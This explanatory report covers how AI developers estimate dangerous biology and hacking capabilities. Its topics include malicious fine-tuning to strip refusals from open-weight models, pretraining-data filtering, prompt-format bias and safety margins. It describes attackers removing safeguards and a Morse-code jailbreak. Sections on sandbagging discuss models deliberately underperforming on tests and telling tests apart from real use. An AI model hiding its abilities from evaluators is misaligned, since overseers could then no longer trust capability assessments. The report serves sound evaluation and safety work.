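In the comparison, gpt-oss had the advantage of specialised training that o3 lacked. For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 so that refusals would not lower its scores. For hacking, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. They expect most remaining differences in set-up also favoured gpt-oss, which makes it more likely that o3 was actually more capable where it scored higher.

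But the conclusion also depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly and on the tests covering the skills that matter. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack, and some have margins of error of several points. The training data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, the scaffolds were basic, and the researchers did not try further pretraining on hazardous text. The scores reflect a serious effort but could still underestimate what a malicious fine-tuner could achieve.

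The comparison with rival open models has a different weakness. The researchers did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could get from those models. This probably made the extra risk from releasing gpt-oss look larger than it was, so it doesn't weaken the case for release. But nobody knows whether gpt-oss had any real lead in biology over a rival with the same training.

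Comparing each new model with those already available is also a limited safety rule. A developer can always point to a rival that is nearly as capable, and many small increases in capability could still add up to dangerous open models. OpenAI's researchers warn of this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

### Open models have moved on

The study's conclusion applies to a model from 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later recorded scores on Cybench's hacking challenges of 49.5% for gpt-oss, 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for DeepSeek V3.1. None of these models had been maliciously fine-tuned. In an earlier test by Meta, which used a different set-up, gpt-oss-120b had solved only 11 of the 40 Cybench challenges, so even the baseline for measuring an attacker's gains varies between testers.

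Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how quickly open models have improved. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench test at the end of 2025. Irregular found that K3 was much more reliable over long hacking sessions than the open models it had tested before, and was better at using feedback from tools and recovering from failed approaches. These abilities are close to the general skills that gpt-oss lacked, and K3 may have acquired them without anyone training it for an attack.

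Closed models were still well ahead. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another open Chinese model, scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, so an attacker would have had few refusals to remove.

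OpenAI's method is still useful for such models. An evaluator can remove the refusals, train the model in the dangerous subject, give it tools, and test it again. But the comparison model has to change. Scoring below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. By the time of the study, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. An open model that scores below a closed model treated as High could still be dangerous.

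### Models that never learned the material

An attacker who removes refusals gets back whatever the model learned in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering the pretraining data makes an attack harder. They took their *Deep Ignorance* models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them on scientific text about hazardous biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of this text. That is more than ten times as many steps as safeguards added after pretraining usually withstand, since those tend to fail within several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times, updating all the weights in two runs and training a small add-on in the other two. The filtered models were the most resistant in nearly every comparison.

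Each attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, which costs a tiny fraction of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed. The results therefore show that an attacker with modest resources would struggle, but not how a well-funded one would do. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process too burdensome for most attackers.

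A second experiment helps distinguish recovery from new learning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach them very little about biological weapons. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same, but circuit breaking, the main alternative to filtering, quickly stopped working. The circuit-broken models had evidently kept knowledge that unrelated training could bring back, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

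A higher score after training on biology doesn't prove that a model has learned the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on false biology, hoping to make later attacks harder, the models' scores often rose. They suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test, such as easily guessed options. An evaluator who sees a higher WMDP score after malicious fine-tuning could check for this by fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same amount of false or irrelevant text.

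### Supplying the information in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the missing knowledge into the weights, because the filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from biology abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. A search tool could supply such text automatically, which makes filtering a weaker safeguard for agents that can browse.

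This test shows that the models could find an answer in a short passage. Combining many papers into a workable plan would be much harder, and these small models had no training as assistants or agents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if hazardous information is easy to find, the model might add little because people could search for it themselves. A more capable model could add more by explaining the material or spotting errors in someone's plan.

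Circuit breaking can block this use of the prompt, but every combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt. An evaluation that tries only one of these attacks can therefore overestimate a filtered model's robustness.

### Why halving the data had no clear effect

OpenAI had also reduced the amount of hazardous biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data by applying filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether this mattered, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that was trained without the same cuts. After the same training to stop refusing, the two models scored about the same on biology.

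This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, but the two interventions were very different. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed every document it flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Halving a dataset leaves many copies of most facts. Suppose that a fact appears in ten documents and each has an independent 50% chance of removal. The chance that all ten disappear is:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

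If a filter instead caught each document with 99% probability, it would remove all ten about 90% of the time. Real documents are not independent, and a model may need to see a rare fact several times to learn it, but the example shows why removing only some of the documents can have almost no effect on what a model knows.

The two studies also differed in how well they could detect an effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data. gpt-oss and o4-mini could have differed in many other ways, so a small loss of biological knowledge in gpt-oss could have gone unnoticed.

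Casper and colleagues conclude that data filtering can keep a model from gaining a technical capability, but its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They add that model documentation often omits how much data a developer removed, which makes comparisons difficult. The effect of removing an entire scientific field seems to survive later training better than that of removing a narrow topic. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security.

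OpenAI's researchers suggest that attackers may not quickly gain much from further pretraining on biology text, because the missing data seemed to matter little. However, they did not test such pretraining, and they list it among the methods that might have raised their scores.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since tried removing hacking material from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This successor to K3, introduced in October 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed cyber-related data and reinforcement-learning exercises from its training but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it did not want to release open weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

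On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, and about 83% of the improvement remained:

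(81 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83%

General training in coding and agent work probably accounts for much of what was left, which illustrates how hard it is to separate hacking from ordinary programming. The cuts may still have met Moonshot's stated aim. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, slightly more than the released K3.1 Pro but less than the version without the cuts would have scored.

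Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with far more post-training. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained their models from scratch on filtered data. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's pretraining data, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking, so an attacker might recover the missing performance more easily than in a model that had never seen the material.

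Moonshot published the weights in early November 2026, so outside researchers can now test what malicious fine-tuning could recover or add. By early December, nobody appeared to have published such a test. The drop from 90.5% to 81% therefore shows how the model performs as released, but not how much training an attacker would need to reverse it.

A good retest would fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking and record how its score rises with the amount of training. It would also train a second copy on ordinary programming for the same length of time, to see how much of the gain comes from general practice. The most useful comparison would be with the version trained without the cuts, which is not public, so Moonshot is best placed to run the full experiment. Outside researchers could still fine-tune K3.1 Pro and K3 on the same data and compare them on a public test such as ExploitBench.

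## Which test conditions give a cautious upper estimate?

No test gives a true upper bound on what a model can do. The most cautious estimate comes from testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, has had extra training in the dangerous subject and has good tools, using testers at least as capable as the likely attackers. If the weights stay with the developer, a helpful-only model with a strong scaffold may be enough. Multiple-choice scores tend to overstate a model's knowledge, but they aren't an upper bound on what it can do in practice.

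When a model solves a hacking challenge, the testers learn that it can. When it fails, they learn only that one set-up didn't work. Apart from luck and guessing, the best score from any reasonable set-up is therefore a lower bound:

best score found ≤ best score the model could achieve

To use the same score as an upper estimate, the testers need a further claim, which is about people:

score the people of concern could achieve ≤ best score found

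Evaluators can support the claim that a result is a cautious upper estimate by showing that they tried harder than likely attackers would, or had better access, such as a model that doesn't refuse. Listing the techniques they used isn't enough to show this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one framework for naming prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools without linking them to how hard likely attackers would try.

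Users may also find formats that no tester thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody noticed until after the system's release. That was a failure of refusal, but a capability can stay hidden in the same way. The document concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

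### Bounding people and bounding the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an undated essay from the non-profit AI safety lab Redwood Research, describes how to build an upper estimate. Testers choose a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security flaws) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. They design a similar but safe task, get the best performance they can from the model, and use the result to estimate an upper limit for the real measure. A good prompt format helps testers get that performance, but it can't make up for an unrealistic task.

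According to the essay, elicitation can have two purposes. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could get from the model through prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the worst the model itself might do in use, if real inputs bring out dangerous behaviour that the test inputs didn't. In both cases, the developer tests a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents.

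For human misuse, this means comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model and are probably each more skilled. The contractors are not better than the whole open-source community, which keeps publishing new methods. But lone attackers get those methods no sooner than the test team does, so the team can keep up by repeating its tests as new methods appear.

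Repeating the tests works as long as the weights are secure, because the developer can still restrict the model if a new method makes it dangerous. After an open-weight release, the developer can learn of the danger but can't withdraw the model. It would therefore have to forecast before release how far methods will improve, and according to the essay, it is doubtful that any developer can build a stand-in for all future machine-learning research.

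### When is a helpful-only model enough?

Prompting a helpful-only model is convenient because a developer can use the same model for every dangerous subject. Redwood Research argues that prompting such a model is enough if the developer can list the ways the model might underperform, show that helpful-only training would remove most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely.

A model's reluctance to help with harm would probably appear throughout helpful-only training if the training included some dangerous tasks, so the training would penalise the reluctance and should remove it. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to remove if the model does it only on a few important tests, because the model would not underperform during training and there would be nothing to correct.

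If the developer can't rule out such selective sandbagging, it should fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model also holds back on the training examples, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour on the test. Each condition can fail. For example, if ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a model might hold back on only one, which might be in the test set.

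Poor training examples can also limit the result. Human demonstrations can't teach a model to do its best if its best approach differs from what people do. The essay cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that copied the humans might do worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can't reward a good strategy that the model never tries.

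Developers can use Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models to check an elicitation method before relying on it. They hide a known ability in a model and measure how much of it the method recovers. This can show that a method fails, but a success is less conclusive, because a natural obstacle may work differently from a planted one. Developers also can't run this test for an ability they don't know how to produce.

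### How each test condition can mislead

The table shows the likely direction of error in six common conditions. "Knowledge" means what the released model has learned, and "practical ability" means what a capable attacker could do with the model. The entries combine results from different models and tests, so they don't indicate the size of the error.

| Test condition | Knowledge | Practical ability |
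|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model with its template, written answers | Too low if it refuses | Too low |
| Multiple choice with letter-likelihood scoring | Usually too high | No estimate |
| Cloze scoring | Often too low | No estimate |
| Base model with a few-shot prompt | Depends on the scoring rule | Much too low |
| Helpful-only model with a scaffold | Somewhat too low | Somewhat too low |
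| Fine-tuned model with tools | Can be too high | Closest to an upper estimate, but can still be too low |

A base model's low score on a hacking exercise says little about what the same weights could do after further training.

Fine-tuning and web browsing can give a model information it didn't have at release. This makes the score a poor measure of the released model's knowledge but a better measure of the risk, since an attacker could do the same. Crude fine-tuning can also damage a model's answers, as it did in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests. An evaluator should therefore also test the helpful-only version on the same tasks and use whichever score is higher.

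### Why letter-likelihood scoring can't bound practical ability

Scoring multiple-choice questions by the likelihood of each answer letter gives a high estimate of a model's knowledge, because the model only has to assign the right letter a higher probability than the other three, and the software ignores any refusal. A badly suited template can still make the score too low, as Hua and colleagues found with Gemma-2, so an evaluator should also judge some written answers.

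A generous test of knowledge could in principle support a claim about practical ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument, which holds that a model can't do a dangerous task because it lacks a skill the task requires. In virology, the argument would work only if the model scored close to chance, the missing knowledge were essential, and attackers had no way of supplying it.

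Many current models fail the first requirement because they score far above chance on WMDP. Even when a model scores near chance, an attacker may be able to supply the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use a hazardous passage placed in the prompt.

If the score is high, the argument no longer applies, and the test can't show whether the model could carry out a plan. It doesn't measure whether the model can order steps, notice a failed step or recover from a mistake. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that scores for knowledge, refusal and the harmfulness of answers can't substitute for one another. They warn that knowledge scores alone overstate risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them.

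### Taking the best of several formats

An evaluator who doesn't know which format suits a model can try several and report the best score. This helps to correct for bad formats, but it also rewards luck. Take a model whose true accuracy is 60% in each of eight formats, meaning that it would score 60% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of each score is:

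√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 points

Some formats will score above 60% by chance, and the evaluator will choose the luckiest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect. When all the candidates are equally good, it reduces to:

average overstatement = multiplier × the part of the standard error that the candidates don't share

The multiplier is the average maximum of several random draws from a standard normal distribution, one per format. It is about 1.03 for four formats, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16. If the eight formats' errors are independent, the best score is too high by 1.42 × 3.5 ≈ 5 points on average, so the evaluator would typically report about 65%.

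In practice the errors are correlated, because every format uses the same 200 questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all eight scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help one format beat another. If *d* is the share of questions on which two equally accurate formats give different results, and *n* is the number of questions, then:

unshared error = √(d ÷ 2n)

With *d* at 10%, the unshared error is about 1.6 points and the best score averages about 62%. Correlation on this scale is plausible because, in Hua and colleagues' human check, all 12 templates produced the same verdict on 73% of the questions across six benchmarks. The random error that the templates share can also make the best score too high or too low.

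Choosing the best of several formats raises the score more on tests with fewer questions. If errors are independent, choosing the best of eight would add about 11 points on a test with 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, but only about two on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

Hu and Tang observed the effect in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. When 16 questions were used to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions, and the gap fell to 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. These models reused the same questions over many rounds, so choosing once among eight formats should usually inflate the score less.

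Leaderboards have the same problem when they pick the best of many models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models. They estimate that top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the correction lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

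### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The usual remedy is to split the questions. The evaluator tries all eight formats on 100 of them, picks the best, and reports only its score on the other 100. Luck in the first half can't raise the score in the second, so the average is again 60%. But the reported score is now based on half as many questions, so its standard error rises from 3.5 points to 4.9. Averaging the results over many random splits makes the estimate less dependent on any one split.

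*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on maths and law questions, using software to search for better prompts for 11 open models. Scoring the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it gave results that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Averaging over ten splits came closer to the reference than a single split in three of four comparisons.

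Part of those differences comes from the reference, which is a weighted average over several prompts. The weights barely favour the better prompts. For example, two prompts scoring 60% and 65% would get about 49% and 51% of the weight. SIREN, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the same weighting, which helps explain why it came closest. Someone worried about an attacker's best prompt should choose the single best prompt in each split, because an average over prompts would usually be too low.

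It is better to remove the bias and then openly add a margin than to keep the inflated maximum. The maximum errs on the safe side, but the size of its error depends on how many formats the evaluator tried and how many questions there were, which has nothing to do with how good attackers are. If the chosen format scores 60% on 100 held-out questions, a one-sided 95% upper limit is about 68%. This limit covers luck in the choice of questions, but not the possibility that the evaluator picked the wrong format or that all eight are poor.

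### Estimating performance over many prompts

Eight formats are only a small sample of what users might try. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 175 different wordings of the instructions for a typical task. They propose several ways to summarise the results for different purposes:

maximum = score with the best wording

average = mean score over all wordings

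saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

combined score = saturation × maximum

For dangerous capabilities, the maximum is the most relevant score, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. The average is useful to a developer who wants a model to work whatever the wording, and the combined score suits a product that needs both peak performance and reliability. On one rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum of 74% and an average of 17%, giving a combined score of about 32%. Reporting only the average or the combined score would hide what the model could do with a good prompt.

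Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the best wording on new samples. They tried many wordings on only 100 samples each, so chance could add several points to the highest score, though it can't explain a gap as large as 74% to 17%.

Testing every question with every wording is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval, which tests each prompt on only some of the questions. In its simplest form, it then fits this model to the results:

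P(correct) = σ(quality of the prompt − difficulty of the question)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitted model predicts the missing results, and the evaluator can then calculate the spread of scores over all the prompts. Polo and colleagues get accurate estimates for 100 prompt templates on MMLU using about as much compute as two ordinary test runs.

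The 95th percentile of a model's scores across prompts can be interpreted as the performance an expert prompt writer could achieve. Unlike the maximum, it doesn't keep rising just because the evaluator tests more prompts of the same kind. It is a sensible first estimate of what a skilled user could get from a model. However, it depends on which prompts are in the pool, and an attacker could write a better one. Extreme percentiles also take more test runs to estimate than the median does.

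The simple version assumes that a better prompt helps with every question. If a prompt's only effect is to stop a model from refusing questions about pathogens, this assumption fails and the method could miss the effect. An evaluator could reduce the problem by using a helpful-only model or by analysing the pathogen questions separately. Analysing each subject separately is useful anyway, because overall scores can hide the effect of templates. Across 15 open models, Polo and colleagues found fairly small differences between templates in overall MMLU scores, but most models' scores varied by around 10 points within a typical subject.

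### Adding a safety margin

Even a careful test misses some capability, and methods improve afterward. An example protocol from METR (2024) therefore adds a safety margin to cover later gains. Those gains could come from the developer's own work before the next evaluation or from outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the developer's alert threshold is 50%. Allowing for luck in the choice of tasks adds about 8 points. UK AISI's agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after a large increase in the token limit, so a developer with a low limit might add another 8, for a cautious estimate of 46%. Adding the two allowances together assumes the worst case for both, but it reduces the margin below the threshold from 20 points to 4, and that margin must also cover any gains from new scaffolds and training methods before the next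 test.

The margin for later improvements should depend on how soon the developer can test again and whether it can act on the result. For a closed model with secure weights, the margin needs to cover improvements made before the next evaluation, but an open-weight model needs a much larger margin because its release is permanent.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. When both models are tested as released, the framework treats an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower score than a closed one. If the developer has tested a maliciously fine-tuned version, it shouldn't lower the threshold score by the full amount, because the test result already reflects part of the danger.

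### Assuming that the model is trying

All these estimates assume the model does its best under at least one of the test conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can act exactly like one that lacks the ability. According to the paper, pushing such a model harder doesn't solve the problem, but a more discerning evaluator might. It also predicts that adding random noise to the weights should bring back the answers a model was hiding.

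Redwood Research suggests looking for indirect evidence of sandbagging. A developer can check whether the model can devise a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while solving harder ones. Formatting errors can also produce the last two signs, so evaluators should read the replies before suspecting sandbagging.

According to the essay, the models of the time couldn't sandbag selectively, so prompting a helpful-only version was enough. That judgment needs fresh evidence for each new model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

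### The cost of overestimating

Assuming that every model is dangerous would avoid underestimates, but it wouldn't help an evaluator decide which models need stronger safeguards. A WMDP alert threshold of 60% would have this problem, because even the weakest of the four open models in Meta's cybersecurity comparison would have triggered it.

Overestimates are especially harmful for open-weight models because they can lead developers to withhold the weights, and the benefits are then lost too. Tse and colleagues list independent safety research, private use on local computers, versions for less common languages, and tools that defenders can adapt to their own systems. These benefits are real, although Z.AI has a commercial interest in this argument.

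An underestimate is still the more serious error, because a developer can delay a release but can't reverse it. When the estimate is uncertain, a staged release lets the developer be cautious without withholding the model from everyone. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to approved security partners first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

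### Recommended conditions for open-weight models

The most informative test of an open-weight model uses a version that doesn't refuse, fine-tuned in the dangerous subject, with browsing, suitable tools and high token limits. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss is the closest published example. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of worst-case testing necessary before release. They argue that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, while simulated attacks on the weights give a tighter upper estimate. The testers should match the best-resourced group likely to attack the model, because one skilled team can publish an unsafe version that anyone can download.

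The helpful-only model with a strong scaffold is the next most valuable condition. It takes fewer resources to test than the fine-tuned version, so the developer should run it first. If it crosses the danger threshold, the developer can stop. If it scores well below the threshold, the developer still needs to test the fine-tuned version, because further training might close the gap.

Knowledge tests rank third. They are most useful for checking whether a developer's filtering of the training data worked. The evaluator should use both multiple-choice and written answers, choose the prompt format using a separate set of questions, and repeat the test with relevant passages added to the prompt. The released model's score with its chat template ranks last, because an attacker can remove the refusals that lower it.

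### Recommended conditions for closed models

Testers of a closed model should start with the helpful-only version and a strong scaffold. Attackers normally can't change the weights, so a model that doesn't refuse already gives testers an advantage over them. The developer should also turn off any filters that run outside the model, and repeat the test when better scaffolds appear. The guide *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside testers at least this level of access, and ideally letting them fine-tune the model.

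Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous subject is the next priority. It is essential if customers can fine-tune the model themselves, if the weights are poorly protected, or if there are signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. It is also worth the effort when the helpful-only score plus its margin is close to the threshold.

The developer should then test the released system with all its safeguards, using people skilled at getting around them. Tse and colleagues would judge a closed model in this form, which is reasonable as long as the safeguards work and nobody steals the weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards. Readers can then distinguish a model that can't help an attacker from one that can but usually refuses.

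Multiple-choice tests rank last for closed models. They are an easy way to track changes between versions, but a developer should still test practical ability after a low score, because a model with a search tool can look up much of the information it lacks.

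## What do developers test and report, and what do the rules ask for?

Developers' reports often leave out details that readers need to judge whether format distorted a dangerous capability score. Anthropic tests versions of its models that don't refuse, but doesn't always say which version produced which score. Reflection, a newer developer of open-weight models, describes its prompts and scoring in detail, but reports no weapons or hacking tests on a version without refusals. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the more specific standards for elicitation are voluntary.

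### The case for reporting both results

In March 2025, Dillon Bowen and three colleagues at FAR.AI argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that each model needs two published results, one without its safeguards and one with them. They describe four possible combinations:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
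|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| Not dangerous | Complies | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous | Refuses | May be safe as a restricted online service, but not with open weights |
| Dangerous | Complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards, readers can't tell the first row from the third, although the model in the third row would be unsafe to release with open weights. If it publishes only the results without safeguards, readers can't tell the third row from the fourth.

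Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have no earlier checkpoint without safeguards that follows instructions well. In that case, Bowen and colleagues say the developer should train a helpful-only model specifically for the evaluation.

They also reviewed what six developers had disclosed by early 2025:

| Developer and model | Disclosure |
|---|---|
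| OpenAI, o1 | Results with and without safeguards, with figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results for a "low-refusal" version, with no refusal rate, and none with safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results with safeguards only, and a remark that refusals had become more frequent |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which didn't name the version tested |
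| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | A brief test of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety evaluation |

Google's omission mattered because its cloud customers could easily remove Gemini 1.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on any data they liked. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some tasks. Outside testers such as METR and the UK institute had mostly worked with the safeguarded versions, possibly because the companies gave them access to no others.

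The review covers only what companies published, so some may have run tests they kept private. It is also nearly two years old. Since then, OpenAI has published its fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss, and Meta has included refusal rates in its report on Code World Model.

### Anthropic's reports in 2026

Anthropic now reports some results for both the helpful-only and the fully trained versions of a model. In July 2026, it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself, and the fully trained version refused. For this risk, those results place the model in the first row of Bowen and colleagues' table.

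In these reports, "without safeguards" can mean that a model had reduced safety training or that it ran without outside filters. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the influence-campaign result for a variant with reduced safety training. In a separate set of tests, Opus 5.5 worked as a coding and computer-use agent with its refusal training intact but without the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison.

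The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it can be to tell which version of a model produced a score. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including an earlier helpful-only one. Refusals tended to lower scores in expert red teaming, in trials with human participants and in the automated tests for known biological weapons, so Anthropic took "several" of those scores from the helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final model. But the card's summary states that all the evaluations, not just those for novel weapons, used the final snapshot.

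The difference could matter because Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. If the 0.81 came from the earlier snapshot, the final model with its refusals removed might score higher because it had more training, or lower because extra training doesn't improve every skill. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects it may also have been worse at judging its own scientific plans. The uncertainty had little effect on the decision here because Anthropic already assumed the model could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and applied the matching protections.

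The same card contains a good example of a confound in a test that developers use to assess risk. Anthropic had rewritten its software for the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings:

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 was ahead by three points with the old software, but Mythos 5 was ahead by four with the new software. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for its risk assessment, which is reasonable because both models scored far above the expert average of 0.22. The differences would matter to anyone who wanted to know which model was better at virology, or whether a new model had improved by a few points. Anthropic published both sets of scores, so readers can see how much the software affects the results.

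Anthropic has also checked transcripts for refusals. For Claude Opus 4.6, it randomly selected 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations and had another model look for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But the sample combined transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only model, so a single overall rate would not show how often the model that produced a particular score had refused.

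A product's name may not identify the underlying model that an outside researcher has tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations. A low biology score for Fable could therefore reflect its safeguards, and would be poor evidence of Mythos's biology capabilities.

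### Reflection's report on Beam

Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes formats in unusual detail, giving the reasoning setting, the limits on text and time, the number of attempts and the scoring rule for most tests.

For chemistry, Reflection used WMDP's 408 questions with letter-likelihood scoring. Each prompt contained a short description of the task, the question, four lettered options and "Answer:", with no solved examples. Beam scored 62.4%, and the compared models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection cautions that the score doesn't show whether a model would help someone who asked, or whether it could combine its knowledge into a multi-step plan.

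These caveats are all reasons not to read too much into a high score, but Beam's score could also be too low. Beam is a reasoning model, and this method gives it no chance to reason. Reflection also doesn't say in its description of the prompt whether it used the chat template, and a poorly suited template can lower a model's score by far more than the 16 points between Beam and the leader. Reflection nevertheless describes Beam's capabilities on this test as "limited" and uses the result in its overall judgment on chemical weapons.

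The biology tests show how a small formatting problem can affect scores. The testing software told models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "$LETTERS" stood for the options they chose. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing. Reflection removed the dollar sign from every model's answers before marking them, but doesn't say how many answers this recovered.

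Reflection treats refusals differently from one biology test to another. On World-Class Biology, which asks for written answers, Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9%. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 37.9% and 42.8%. Excluding the refused questions gives 39.8% and moves Beam from eighth place to sixth among 13 models. On three other exams, Reflection counted refusals as wrong and didn't report how many there were. On one of these, about dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first with 61% and the next four models were within a point of it. If even 2% of a rival's answers were refusals, the order could be wrong.

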